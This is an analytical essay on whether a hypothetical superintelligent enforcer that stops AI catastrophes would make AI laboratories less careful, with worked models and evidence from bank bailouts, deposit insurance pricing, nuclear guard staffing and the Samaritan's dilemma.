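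The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the main numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which laboratories working at full speed complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule set the pace that was best for the three laboratories together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%. If only one laboratory slowed to that pace, the others would slow much less, and the chance would still be 57%.

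The laboratories race mainly because each wants to win the prize and each counts only a third of the danger it adds, since the other two would share the loss. If speed no longer helped a laboratory win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If speed still helped but each laboratory counted all the danger it created, it would fall only to 33%.

The contest for the prize therefore explains 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if removed first and 39% if removed second, for an average of 65%. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the average is 44%, so the contest isn't always the larger cause.

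Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. If it led every laboratory to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The laboratories would respond to the added safety by using 75% of their computing power for capability research instead of 50%, which would offset some of the benefit.

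Gan doesn't consider a backstop enforcer, but the model's equations allow a rough inference about one. The table is for a hypothetical enforcer that catches 90% of near-catastrophes. If a laboratory loses nothing when the enforcer stops it, it carries on and may cause further near-catastrophes, so the figure for catastrophes is somewhat more than a tenth of the figure for near-catastrophes.

| What the enforcer does | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of a near-catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe |
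|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Takes nothing from a laboratory it stops | 95% | 81% | 15% |
| Takes everything from a laboratory it stops | about 50% | about 75% | 11% |
| Takes nothing, but speed no longer helps win the prize | 34% | 70% | 11% |
| Takes everything, and speed no longer helps win the prize | 0.3% | 12% | 1% |

When laboratories have nothing of their own to lose, they race as fast as they can. But they were already so reckless that near-catastrophes rise only from 75% to 81%, and the enforcer remains nearly as beneficial. Ending the reward for speed makes a much larger difference, but only if laboratories still have something to lose. Otherwise they have little reason to wait, and even a mild preference for earlier profits keeps them moving quickly.

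If the enforcer confiscated the prize only from the laboratories it stopped, the race would continue, because the fastest laboratory could still hope to avoid being stopped. The enforcer would have to make speed less valuable for everyone, for example by holding all laboratories to a common pace. An enforcer that waited until the last moment could not do this. Gan finds that laboratories would also slow down if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could then get ahead.

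A guarantee would do more harm if laboratories had already agreed to be careful. Under the common rule, they accept a 6% chance of catastrophe. If they then gained an enforcer that caught 90% of near-catastrophes and took nothing from them, the same equations suggest that they would speed up until the chance of a near-catastrophe reached about 30%. The chance of an actual catastrophe would fall only to about 4%, compared with 0.6% if they had kept to the slower pace. So even if moral hazard is a small problem during a race, it could become a large one after a successful agreement to slow down.

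These results depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that result. The model therefore can't prove that real laboratories hurry because of the prize, since they might hurry because they think catastrophe is unlikely. In surveys, AI researchers typically put the chance at 5% to 10%, far below the 75% in Gan's main example, and a laboratory that sees little danger needs less incentive to hurry.

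### Has anyone measured developers relaxing?

No study appears to have measured whether AI developers take less care because they expect a backstop. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports signs that developers neglect catastrophic risks. Some companies have rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or released models before finishing the tests, and 70% of machine-learning experts in a survey wanted safety research to have higher priority. But competition could explain all of this even if no developer expected to be rescued.

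A test like those on German banks would need a change in the protection that developers expect. Strict product liability rules take effect in the European Union on December 9, 2026, and will raise what developers stand to lose there. But the effect may be hard to isolate, because a developer that sells the same model worldwide would probably test it more carefully for every market, leaving researchers without an unaffected group for comparison.

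## Would an enforcer that sees everything and never fails remove the problem?

A central bank works from incomplete information and sometimes acts too late. A superintelligent enforcer might avoid both weaknesses by watching every laboratory and stopping every near-catastrophe in time. Seeing carelessness would do little good unless the enforcer also had the power to respond to it. Never failing would matter much more, but only while the enforcer remained that reliable.

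### When nothing is hidden

The political scientist Rauchhaus challenged the theory that promises of rescue encourage rebellion, using the strict definition of moral hazard, in which the carelessness is hidden. Rauchhaus built a formal model of moral hazard and concluded that it seldom fits humanitarian intervention, because the people whom outsiders might rescue can rarely act in secret. Outsiders who see a group take up arms can still decide whether to help it, whereas an insurer may never learn what its customer did.

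In the earlier example of a house with old wiring, a $1,000 repair halves a 2% chance of losing $200,000. An insurer that can inspect the wiring can offer full cover for $2,000 to owners who make the repair and for $4,000 to those who don't. Owners save $2,000 by spending $1,000, so they make the repair even though the insurer would bear the whole loss. If the insurer can't inspect, it has to charge everyone the same price, and owners have no financial reason to fix the wiring.

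But inspection helps only because the insurer can also change the price. A backstop enforcer might have no similar power. It could watch a laboratory cut its testing from six months to two weeks and have no right to object until the model was about to cause a catastrophe. In the worked model with an intervention cost of zero, catastrophes stay at 1% whether or not the enforcer can see how little the actor spends on care. They would fall to 0.1% if the enforcer could require the care the actor would have taken without an enforcer.

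Rauchhaus is therefore right that open carelessness is a different problem, but it can be just as dangerous. It may still count as moral hazard, because one textbook definition that Rauchhaus cites covers any action that the other party cannot perfectly monitor or enforce. That would include carelessness that an enforcer sees but is not allowed to act against.

A narrow mandate might also limit what the enforcer sees. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* calls for minimally intrusive surveillance, with only enough detail to keep the peace. The enforcer would need to notice preparations for an invasion, which is easy, or for bioterrorism, which is probably a little harder, according to the post. It may not need to check how well a laboratory tests its models. It might therefore know that a model had become dangerous without knowing whether the laboratory had been careless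 or unlucky.

If the mandate let the enforcer publish what it saw, insurers could charge careless laboratories more for cover against ordinary accidents, and governments could fine them. This might restore a good deal of care, provided governments still worried about a danger they expected the enforcer to stop.

### Why the enforcer can't refuse

An insurer can also cancel a reckless customer's policy, but the enforcer can't withdraw its protection from a reckless laboratory, because the catastrophe would harm everyone. The laboratories know that they will stay protected for this reason.

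Buchanan's *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025) describes a milder form of this problem. A Samaritan wants to help someone in need and wants that person to work. The table, which Sescon reproduces in *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma*, ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) and lists the Samaritan's ranking first.

| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
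|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan refuses | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the recipient does, the Samaritan prefers to help. The recipient can count on this and works less, so the Samaritan gets a payoff of 3 instead of 4. If the Samaritan refused to help, the recipient would work, but both would be worse off than if the Samaritan had helped an idle recipient. A threat to refuse is therefore hard to believe.

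Buchanan thought that Samaritans needed what an article on ProMarket calls strategic courage, the willingness to refuse help now, even though refusing hurts them, so that the recipient makes an effort later. A charity can refuse because someone who goes without its help for a month can still find a job. If an enforcer let a catastrophe happen so that laboratories would be more careful afterwards, the catastrophe might kill everyone who could learn from it.

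The table shows what Buchanan called the active dilemma. In the passive version, the Samaritan would rather not help someone who is working, and steps in only to prevent something worse. Sescon compares this to a ransom. The passive version is closer to the position of a last-resort enforcer, which would ideally have nothing to do. In one stable outcome the recipient works and the Samaritan stays out, and in the other the recipient doesn't work and the Samaritan helps. The side that commits first can choose between them, so a mandate that makes the enforcer wait until everyone else has failed lets the laboratories choose.

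Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. If a poor farmer who works four hours a day receives more food than the family lacks, the farmer may cut back to two. If the farmer has unused land and receives a small tractor and some training, the farmer may work eight hours instead. In data on Philippine households, Sescon found that gifts and remittances were generally associated with less work, but with more work among people who already worked long hours. An enforcer that only switches off dangerous models is more like the food than the tractor, because it does part of the laboratory's job.

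Economists know a similar problem as the soft budget constraint. According to Roland's *Soft Budget Constraint* (2018), János Kornai first proposed the idea to explain why shortages were so common under socialism. Economists have since applied it mostly to an investor who would like to rule out a bailout but chooses to grant one when the time comes.

Suppose a ministry has spent 100 on a half-built factory that is worthless unless it is finished. Finishing it would cost another 50 and produce a factory worth 80. The ministry would never have agreed to spend 150 on something worth 80, but the first 100 is gone, so spending the other 50 now looks sensible. Managers who foresee this can propose wasteful projects with low initial estimates. The ministry could abandon one factory, at a loss of 30, to show other managers that it was serious. The enforcer can't make an example in this way, because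 it would have to let a catastrophe happen.

The enforcer can, however, commit to what it will do after it has stopped the danger. Sescon describes the usual remedies for the dilemma as announcing rules in advance and giving the decision to an agent instructed to follow them. The enforcer could be such an agent. A government might hesitate to dismantle a valuable laboratory once the danger had passed, because doing so would no longer prevent anything. A machine built to follow its mandate would carry out the penalty anyway.

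One commenter on the night-watchman post thought that an ASI might make commitments much more credible, but doubted that this would help much, because states could already make strong commitments if they knew what they wanted to commit to. The post also leaves some room for leniency, because it suggests that the enforcer could settle unclear cases by working out what bargain among the world powers would be fair, in proportion to their power. A laboratory backed by a superpower might reasonably hope that an unclear case would go its way.

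### What recklessness costs if the enforcer never fails

Buchanan's dilemma exists only because the Samaritan cares whether the recipient works. An enforcer that never failed and whose only task was to prevent catastrophes would have no reason to care whether laboratories took precautions. Other people would care, because they would bear the remaining losses.

One problem is that the enforcer may have to intervene often. When the catch rate is 100%, the actor in the worked model never suffers a catastrophe and worries only about the intervention cost. If that cost is 50, the enforcer has to stop 20 projects in every thousand. If it is 5, the enforcer has to stop 200, and if it is zero, all of them. Laboratories would in effect be relying on the enforcer to do their testing. Each intervention could also disrupt people who had done nothing wrong, such as customers who relied on the laboratory's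 model.

Carelessness would also cause more accidents below the intervention threshold, since the testing that prevents catastrophes prevents smaller failures too. Suppose there are ten smaller accidents for every near-catastrophe. Without an enforcer, a thousand projects lead to 10 catastrophes and 100 smaller accidents. With an infallible enforcer and an intervention cost of 5, they lead to no catastrophes and 2,000 smaller accidents. The 1,900 extra accidents would cancel the benefit if each did about 1/190 as much harm as a catastrophe. If a catastrophe would kill a billion people, that means more than five million deaths per accident, and an enforcer with any sensible threshold would step in to prevent accidents that large. Laboratories would also fear lawsuits and lost customers, so they probably wouldn't become this careless.

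Slow harms are more worrying, because they may never cross a threshold. A commenter on the night-watchman post mentioned two that the enforcer might miss: gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the world, and propaganda that one country's superintelligence aims at another. The enforcer could stop the propaganda, but it would have to judge which kinds of influence were legitimate. The commenter added that enforced peace might make disempowerment easier to avoid, because states would be under less pressure to compete.

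People may also learn exactly how much the enforcer will tolerate. Buchanan made a similar point about property, according to the ProMarket article. He argued that owners won't act against violations that cost them less than enforcement would, so violators have nothing to fear. The protected governments discussed earlier had fewer civil wars but more repression, which suggests how serious tolerated harms can be. An enforcer that stepped in when total harm passed a threshold would catch some of the harms that build up, but it could also reward laboratories for failing together.

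Some actors might approach the threshold on purpose. If states could no longer threaten war, they might instead threaten to start a project that would force the enforcer to intervene. Suppose an intervention would cost a state 2 but cost its neighbors 10 in lost trade. The neighbors would rather pay the state 5 to drop the project, even though they knew the enforcer would prevent any catastrophe. The threat would be much less believable if the intervention cost the state 20.

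Powerful states could also demand concessions before the enforcer existed. The night-watchman post accepts that China might not agree to the plan without an explicit exception for an invasion of Taiwan, which the researcher would regret. Every later proposal to amend the mandate would give states another chance to bargain for exceptions.

The smaller harms could also lead people to demand a wider mandate. If an accident killed thousands of people while the enforcer watched, its inaction would be hard to explain. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, points out that leaders have to be seen doing something after a major disaster, even if the disaster's causes are uncertain. Lowering the enforcer's threshold would be an obvious response. Each reduction would prevent some accidents but leave people with fewer decisions of their own, so the limited enforcer could become an unlimited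 one without a single catastrophe. Requiring the major powers to agree on amendments would slow this down, but the mandate could still widen gradually as the enforcer settled unclear cases.

Someone who values freedom might still think all of this worth accepting. If the enforcer never failed, much of the spending on care against catastrophe would be wasted, and the only reason to take care would be to avoid interventions. If each intervention cost the world 5 and the laboratory had to pay for it, it would be reasonable for the enforcer to stop one project in five, because preventing more interventions would cost more than it saved.

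Courts and regulators already deal with smaller accidents, and the survivors can change the rules afterwards. An enforcer that corrected all the carelessness it saw would have to supervise almost everything people did. This argument against intervening seems fairly strong for accidents whose victims can sue or vote. It is much weaker for people whose government abuses them just below the threshold for intervention, since they are harmed by a freedom that somebody else enjoys.

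### What if the enforcer disappears?

An enforcer that people have relied on for years can leave them worse off than if it had never existed. The table applies the worked model, with a private loss of 100 and a 90% catch rate, to the case where the enforcer vanishes and actors go on taking as little care as before.

| Intervention cost C | Catastrophes with the enforcer | Catastrophes just after it vanishes |
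|---|---|---|
| Never had an enforcer | 1% | 1% |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.18% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.053% | 0.53% |

If the enforcer took nothing from those it stopped, catastrophes become ten times as common after it disappears as they would be if nobody had ever built it. If it took 200 per intervention, people keep more careful habits than they would have formed alone, and until those habits fade they are safer than if the enforcer had never existed.

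With a cost of 50, the result depends on how long the enforcer lasts. If each actor carries out one project a year, each year with the enforcer lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.82 percentage points, and each year that actors keep their old habits afterwards raises it by the same amount. If they took five years to change, the enforcer would have to work for more than five years to do more good than harm.

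The more reliable a free enforcer is, the more dangerous it is to lose. At a catch rate of 99%, the actor spends nothing on care, so if the enforcer vanished, the actor's next project would certainly end in catastrophe.

In the model, care is spending that an actor can raise at any time. In practice, laboratories would also need people who knew how to contain a dangerous AI model, and after several decades of relying on the enforcer there might be none. If laboratories knew when the enforcer would retire, they could train such people in advance. It would be worse if the enforcer failed without anyone noticing, because people would keep relying on it until the first catastrophe.

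### More guards and less security

Relying on a second layer of protection has a real-world parallel in nuclear security. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could make the facilities less secure.

Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, gives Sagan's three reasons. An extra guard might be working for the terrorists, as an extra engine on an aircraft adds a chance of fire. Guards may also make less effort because they expect their colleagues to do the job, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel secure may take on riskier projects, much like the laboratory in Trammell's model.

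*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn 2004) shows how much the danger from shirking depends on how strong the shirking is. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compares this with guards who lose 15% or 5% of their current effectiveness each time a guard is added. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, assuming the guards succeed or fail independently.

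| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the total collapse implausible, because many facilities around the world use large numbers of guards. But no public data showed which curve was right, and Sagan didn't recommend against hiring more guards.

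More support can also make people try harder. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn expects they would be much more likely to stay and fight if they thought they could win. This resembles the systemic insurance effect among banks.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Shirking alone wasted guards but didn't stop security from reaching its target, whereas the threat from insiders made the extra hiring backfire. The shirking result depends partly on an assumption that guards never lose more than 45% of their effectiveness. Even with that limit, the simulated facility needs about 75% more guards than normal to match the protection that the normal number would provide without shirking. Riskier projects didn't cause a failure by themselves, but they left the system more exposed to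 insiders.

*Redundancy and Reliability*, a short theoretical paper that builds on Sagan's work, finds that adding members to a team always reduces each member's effort and can make the team less reliable. Whether reliability falls depends on how much a member saves by relaxing a little. With the worked model's original risk curve, extra members don't change the team's reliability. If each member would lose 100 in a disaster that happens only when all of them fail, the chance of disaster stays at 1% whether the team has one member or five, because the five split the care that one would have taken alone.

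Some proposals guard against failure by building several enforcers. The night-watchman post suggests that one AI system could decide what to do while another checks that the decision is within the mandate, or that an American and a Chinese night watchman could oversee each other. These systems might not shirk as people do, but they could share a flaw, and the laboratories they oversee might become even less careful because there are two enforcers.

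Bunn proposes using mock attacks, which American nuclear plants already have to undergo, to measure shirking. Governments could test whether laboratories can shut down a dangerous model on their own while the enforcer stands by. But the guards know when a mock attack is taking place, and laboratories that knew about a drill could prepare for it and then go back to relying on the enforcer.

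## Which mandates encourage recklessness, and which encourage excessive caution?

The same mandate can make one laboratory more careful and another less careful. In the worked model, actors take less care if their private loss is larger than the intervention cost and more care if it is smaller. The table shows three actors under an enforcer with a 90% catch rate and an intervention cost of 50.

| Private loss L | Near-catastrophes without the enforcer | Near-catastrophes with it | Catastrophes with it |
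|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 2.2% | 0.22% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.069% |

The first actor might be a start-up about to run out of money, and the last might be an established company that expects decades of profits. The start-up more than doubles its spending on care, from 1.6 to 3.8, while the established company cuts its spending from 6.9 to 5.0. A researcher who studied only established companies would find moral hazard and miss the opposite effect at start-ups. Catastrophes become less likely at all three, but the enforcer does far more good at the start-up.

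Santos and Suarez (2013) find a similar split in a model of banks that must hold a minimum amount of cash. The requirement leads banks whose failure would probably endanger the whole system to take more precautions against a crisis, but it leads other banks to take fewer.

An enforcer could keep the established company from relaxing by taking more from actors that have more to lose. If it took 1,000 from that company, the company's near-catastrophes would stay at 0.1% and its catastrophes would fall to 0.01%. The start-up is a harder case because it may be unable to pay 50. If it owns only 5 and loses all of it whatever happens, its near-catastrophes stay at 20% and its catastrophes fall only to 2%. The enforcer would have to take something other than money, such as the founders' permission to work on AI, or collect the money before anything went wrong.

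### When the enforcer stops the wrong project

Suppose the enforcer mistakenly stops 2% of safe projects. If each stop costs the owner 200, a safe project carries an expected loss of 4, so owners won't start one worth less than 4. If each stop costs 50, the enforcer deters only safe projects worth less than 1.

For an actor with a private loss of 100, raising the intervention penalty from 50 to 200 cuts the catastrophe rate among risky projects from 0.18% to 0.053%, but it also eliminates every safe project worth between 1 and 4. The higher penalty may look like an easy choice if a catastrophe is bad enough. If the world would lose a million in the same units, the higher penalty prevents an average loss of about 1,300 per risky project.

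But laboratories count only their own profits. A medical model might earn its developer 3 and be worth 3,000 to patients. The higher penalty would then do more harm than good if there were more than about 43 such projects for every 100 risky ones. Excessive caution is therefore most worrying when the people who would benefit from a project don't decide whether to start it.

Greater accuracy eases the conflict. If mistaken stops fell from 2% to 0.5%, an intervention cost of 200 would deter only safe projects worth less than 1, as a cost of 50 did before. Catastrophes would fall by more than two-thirds. The enforcer could also compensate people it stopped by mistake, if it could later tell that their projects had been safe.

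Mistakes also weaken the reward for being careful, though they have to be common before this matters. With an intervention cost of 200, a 2% rate of mistaken stops raises near-catastrophes only from 0.53% to 0.54%. If the enforcer stopped half of all safe projects, near-catastrophes would double to 1.1%, because being careful would do much less to reduce a laboratory's chance of being stopped.

### Bagehot's rule and what became of it

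Central banks have long tried to rescue banks without making rescue attractive. In 1873 Walter Bagehot, the editor of *The Economist*, argued that in a panic the Bank of England should lend freely, at a high interest rate, against any collateral considered good in normal times. Mishkin and White (2014), in *Unprecedented Actions*, explain that the high rate discourages banks from borrowing more than they need and encourages them to repay once the panic is over.

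The Bank had acted this way in May 1866. It refused to save Overend, Gurney, an insolvent firm that was one of the world's largest dealers in short-term loans. When the firm's collapse caused a panic, the Bank lent to everyone else with acceptable collateral while raising its interest rate from 7% to 10%.

A lender of last resort can charge only what borrowers will accept. The Richmond Fed points out that a penalty rate should be above what a firm pays in normal times but below what the market charges in a panic, since otherwise nobody would borrow. An enforcer has no such limit, because a laboratory can't refuse to be stopped. The enforcer could therefore make an intervention worse for the laboratory than the catastrophe would have been.

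The collateral rule rewards banks that bought sound assets before the crisis. An enforcer could similarly treat a laboratory more gently if it had kept good test records and maintained a working shutdown system. The laboratory would then have a reason to keep up safeguards that it might otherwise neglect because it was relying on the enforcer.

Historians disagree about how long central banks followed Bagehot. Calomiris, Flandreau and Laeven (2016), in *Political Foundations of the Lender of Last Resort*, find that most broadly followed his principles until the Second World War, and that almost unlimited protection of banks became normal afterwards, especially from the 1970s. Mishkin and White conclude that central banks "typically don't follow" the rule, and describe departures from it as early as 1889. They disagree partly because Calomiris and colleagues count a rescue as following Bagehot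 if other banks share the risk. In both accounts, early rescuers required somebody to pay.

In 1889 the Comptoir d'Escompte, one of the largest French banks, became insolvent after backing an attempt to corner the copper market. The Banque de France lent it 140 million francs against all its assets, good and bad. The authorities made other banks guarantee the first 40 million of any losses, choosing them partly for their involvement in the copper scheme. The Comptoir's directors paid severe financial penalties. A year later the Bank of England organised a similar rescue of Barings, and the Barings family had to cover losses from its private fortune.

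When Continental Illinois was failing in 1984, American regulators protected all its creditors, including uninsured ones. Mishkin and White argue that this led creditors of large banks to stop monitoring them and contributed to later crises. They consider providing too little support at least as serious a mistake. From 1930 to 1933, the Federal Reserve interpreted its rules strictly while banks failed, which helped deepen the Great Depression.

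This history favours stopping the disaster and then penalising the people responsible, but the evidence comes from a few episodes that differed in much besides the penalties. France had no other major financial crisis before the First World War, but how much of that was due to the treatment of the Comptoir's directors is unknown. Calomiris and colleagues cite wider research that found growing protection to be the main cause of more frequent and severe banking crises since 1970, though this too relies on comparing very different periods.

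More recent rescues show why it can be hard to penalize a bank while rescuing it. In *Ad Hoc Emergency Liquidity Assistance in the 21st Century*, Kelly, Arnold and colleagues examined 22 emergency loans to individual institutions and found that only "lend freely" survives in practice. A high interest rate drains a weak bank's money and can make its creditors run faster, so officials who began with harsh terms often had to relax them. In all 22 cases the bank also needed a merger, new capital or some other restructuring, and the researchers advise imposing the penalty at that stage.

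An enforcer could easily separate the two steps, because it could switch off a model without first agreeing terms with the laboratory. The danger is that the leniency promised during the emergency continues afterwards. Seru (2025), in *How the Fed became a lender of immediate resort*, complains that over the past 15 years the Federal Reserve has blurred the line between temporary help and protection for insolvent institutions.

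A harsh penalty can also discourage people from asking for help. Tucker (2020), in *Solvency as a Fundamental Constraint on LOLR Policy for Independent Central Banks*, describes how stigma leads sound banks to avoid emergency loans for fear of looking desperate. The Federal Reserve began auctioning loans in December 2007 to get around this stigma, and Mishkin and White report that the auctions grew from $20 billion to more than $400 billion.

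Laboratories might hide dangers for a similar reason. Suppose a laboratory with a private loss of 100 suspects that its model is about to escape. If it is right and says nothing, its expected loss is 55, as in the worked model with an intervention cost of 50. If calling the enforcer also costs the laboratory 50, it will call only when it is at least 91% sure. If calling costs 10, it will call when it is at least 18% sure.

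The discount for reporting would make the laboratory less careful to begin with. If the laboratory always reported dangers in time and the enforcer failed to stop 2% of them, near-catastrophes would rise from 1.8% to 8.5%. Catastrophes would still be slightly rarer than before, at 0.17%. Such a discount is therefore a good idea only if early reports make the enforcer much more reliable.

### Charging for danger in advance

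With a 90% catch rate, a penalty of 50 adds 45 to what an actor expects to lose in a near-catastrophe. An enforcer could get the same effect without penalizing anyone afterwards by charging every project, before it begins, 45 times its chance of a near-catastrophe. The start-up with a private loss of 5 would reduce that chance to 2.2% and pay about 1. It could afford that charge, but it could never have paid the penalty of 50. Trout's proposed public indemnity for AI disasters relies on the same idea.

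There is good evidence that such charges can work in banking. In 1993 the United States stopped charging all banks the same price for deposit insurance and sorted them into nine categories by capital and supervisors' ratings. Two funds provided the insurance, one mainly for commercial banks and one mainly for savings institutions. At first both charged 23 to 31 cents a year per $100 of deposits.

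The commercial banks' fund reached its legal target size in May 1995, so the law required it to cut its prices. By 1996 it charged its safest members nothing and its riskiest 27 cents. The savings fund didn't adopt the same prices until 1997, so for six quarters similar institutions paid different amounts. The gap between the safest and riskiest members was 27 cents in the commercial banks' fund and 8 cents in the savings fund.

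Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, used this accident of timing to study how banks respond to the price of risk. Risky members of the commercial banks' fund, who could save more by improving, were more likely than risky members of the savings fund to move to a better category. Safe members of the commercial banks' fund were less likely than their counterparts in the savings fund to fall to a worse one. Both differences appeared only during the six quarters or just before them, when banks could already see the change coming.

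These results measure changes of category, not bank failures, and more than 90% of the institutions were in the safest category throughout. The smallest drop from that category raised a bank's price by 3 cents in both funds, and only larger drops cost more in the commercial banks' fund than in the other, so safe banks must have been responding to the prospect of a larger drop or to something other than price. Still, this evidence is stronger than most evidence on mandates, because the difference in prices between the funds had little to do with how risky the banks were.

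Shoukry also found that banks worked hard to avoid the charges. Members of the savings fund, who paid more, replaced some of their deposits with loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which didn't count towards the premium. They also held less cash and lent more, apparently to make up for lost profit. Banks with deposits in both funds moved some to the cheaper one, despite rules against it.

Despite this evasion, the savings fund's members earned about 0.17 percentage points less on their assets than comparable members of the other fund, a gap equal to a fifth of their earlier return. Shoukry found no sign that taking more risk would have earned them nearly that much, so paying extra to stay risky made little sense.

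The extra lending suggests that a high charge can encourage risk if it is the same for everyone. To discourage risk, the charge has to rise steeply with danger and cover the dangers that matter. If an enforcer charged laboratories by the size of their training runs, for example, they might train smaller models but give them more dangerous tools.

A charge can also cause excessive caution, because the enforcer may overestimate a safe project's danger. At the rate above, if the enforcer estimated that a perfectly safe project had a 2% chance of a near-catastrophe, its owner would pay 0.9. The expected loss from mistaken stops with a penalty of 50 is about the same, but under a charge the owner pays a small, predictable amount and keeps the project. However, a charge requires a wider mandate, because the enforcer has to assess every project, including the great majority that would never have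 needed stopping.

### Acting before the threshold

An enforcer could instead intervene mildly at the first signs of trouble and more severely if the danger grew. American bank regulators have worked this way since December 1992, under a system called prompt corrective action. They sort banks into five categories by capital. A bank whose capital falls too low must limit its growth and produce a plan to restore its capital. Regulators tighten the restrictions if capital falls further, and they must normally take control of the bank within 90 days once its tangible equity falls to 2% of its assets.

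Early results under prompt corrective action were encouraging. Aggarwal and Jacques (1998), in *Assessing the Impact of Prompt Corrective Action on Bank Capital and Risk*, report that the number of undercapitalised banks fell from 388 at the end of 1991, when Congress passed the law, to 142 a year later and 48 a year after that. Banks were also becoming more profitable, which makes capital easier to raise, but in a comparison of 2,552 banks that accounted for profits, weaker banks still generally raised their capital faster in 1992 and 1993 than in 1991.

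Some economists had feared that banks forced to hold more capital would buy riskier assets to compensate. Compared with stronger banks, weaker banks reduced the share of their assets that regulators classed as risky. The results were mixed for another measure of risk, the share of loans in default or close to it.

The system did much worse in the crisis that began in 2007. By the time the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the system in *Bank Regulation* (2011), more than 300 banks had failed, costing the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that failed after going through prompt corrective action caused the fund a loss, and these losses were about as large, relative to the banks' assets, as those from failed banks that had not gone through it. *Fixing prompt corrective action* reports that failures cost more on average than before the system existed.

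This doesn't prove that early action was useless. The comparison covers only banks that failed, not any that the system saved, and a severe crisis would have raised losses under any rules. However, GAO identified a more basic problem, that capital usually falls only after bad loans, weak earnings and poor management have appeared. By the time capital is low, the bank may be beyond help.

Regulators often saw these earlier signs. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. But regulators acted inconsistently, and in many cases did nothing until the last days. GAO recommended that they consider adding triggers that would force them to act sooner. India's system also covers banks with bad loans or falling profits. A talk published by the Reserve Bank of India says the system is restoring weak banks to health, though the central bank is describing its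 own policy.

A machine that followed its mandate would not hesitate as the regulators did, but it would still need a warning sign that appeared early and was hard to fake. Failed shutdown drills might work, but a model's first escape attempt might come too late.

Acting in stages could also reduce excessive caution. Suppose the enforcer first orders a pause that costs the laboratory 5, and imposes the full cost of 200 only if the laboratory fails to fix the problem. Early signs are less reliable, so the enforcer might wrongly pause 10% of safe projects but wrongly impose the full cost on only 0.1%. A safe project's expected loss would then be 0.7, compared with 4 if the enforcer went straight to the full cost and wrongly imposed it on 2% of safe projects.

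But a laboratory might learn to wait for the pause before doing its own checks. If it could always fix the problem then, it would never face the loss of 200, and would come to rely on the enforcer for testing. The enforcer could discourage this by increasing the penalty for each further pause, but it would then be supervising laboratories continually and would no longer be a last resort.

### Penalising only those at fault

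An enforcer could protect everyone but take something only from whoever caused the danger. Levy Yeyati and Cordella similarly propose that central banks rescue banks only after certain outside shocks. This would combine the value effect with a loss for whoever made the intervention necessary. It would also make the enforcer more like the neutral intervener in Kydd and Straus's model, because neither side could gain by provoking it.

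However, the enforcer might blame the wrong laboratory. The laboratory in the earlier example, which earns 10 a year, had expected earnings of 67 without an enforcer and 167 with one that stopped 90% of other people's catastrophes. If the enforcer wrongly blamed this laboratory for one in twenty of the dangers it stopped, and closed it as a result, the laboratory's expected earnings would be about 155. Even if it were blamed for half of them, its expected earnings would be about 95. Bystanders can therefore tolerate a fair number of mistakes and still have more to protect than they would without an enforcer.

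Failing to blame the culprit may matter more than blaming an innocent laboratory. A culprit that escapes blame half the time faces, on average, only half the penalty, and laboratories could make blame harder to assign by sharing models or hiring contractors to do the riskiest work.

Tucker argues that central banks should never lend to a firm they know to be fundamentally insolvent, because the loan lets short-term creditors get their money out and leaves less for longer-term creditors. He thinks that in a democracy, elected governments should decide who bears such losses. An enforcer that punished laboratories would be making similar decisions about who is to blame. Under a cautious mandate, it might leave those decisions to the courts, but that would bring back the commitment problem, which the enforcer could otherwise solve.

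### Keeping everyone guessing

Central bankers have often preferred not to say whom they will rescue. They call this constructive ambiguity, which Tucker describes as "studied opacity". They hope that banks which can't count on help will prepare for a crisis.

*A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* supports this idea with a formal model. The lender commits to rescuing banks only some of the time, because no one would believe a promise never to rescue them, and a promise always to rescue them would encourage carelessness. Banks respond by holding more capital and cash than the rules require, unless these are too expensive.

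Vinogradov (2010), in *Destructive Effects of Constructive Ambiguity in Risky Times*, reaches a less favourable conclusion by assuming that nobody knows the odds of a rescue. Bankers and depositors can then hold different beliefs about those odds, and good investments may go unfunded.

In an example of Vinogradov's model with invented numbers, a bank can invest 100 in a project that returns 120 four times out of five and 50 otherwise, for an average of 106. Depositors can instead keep their money safe and get back 100. If the government rescues a failed bank, depositors get everything they were promised and the bankers bear the whole shortfall. If the government closes the bank, depositors share what is left and the bankers bear a cost equal to a fifth of the shortfall.

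| Everyone expects | Least that depositors will accept | Most that bankers can promise |
|---|---|---|
| A rescue | 100 | 106 |
| A closure | 112.5 | 116.7 |

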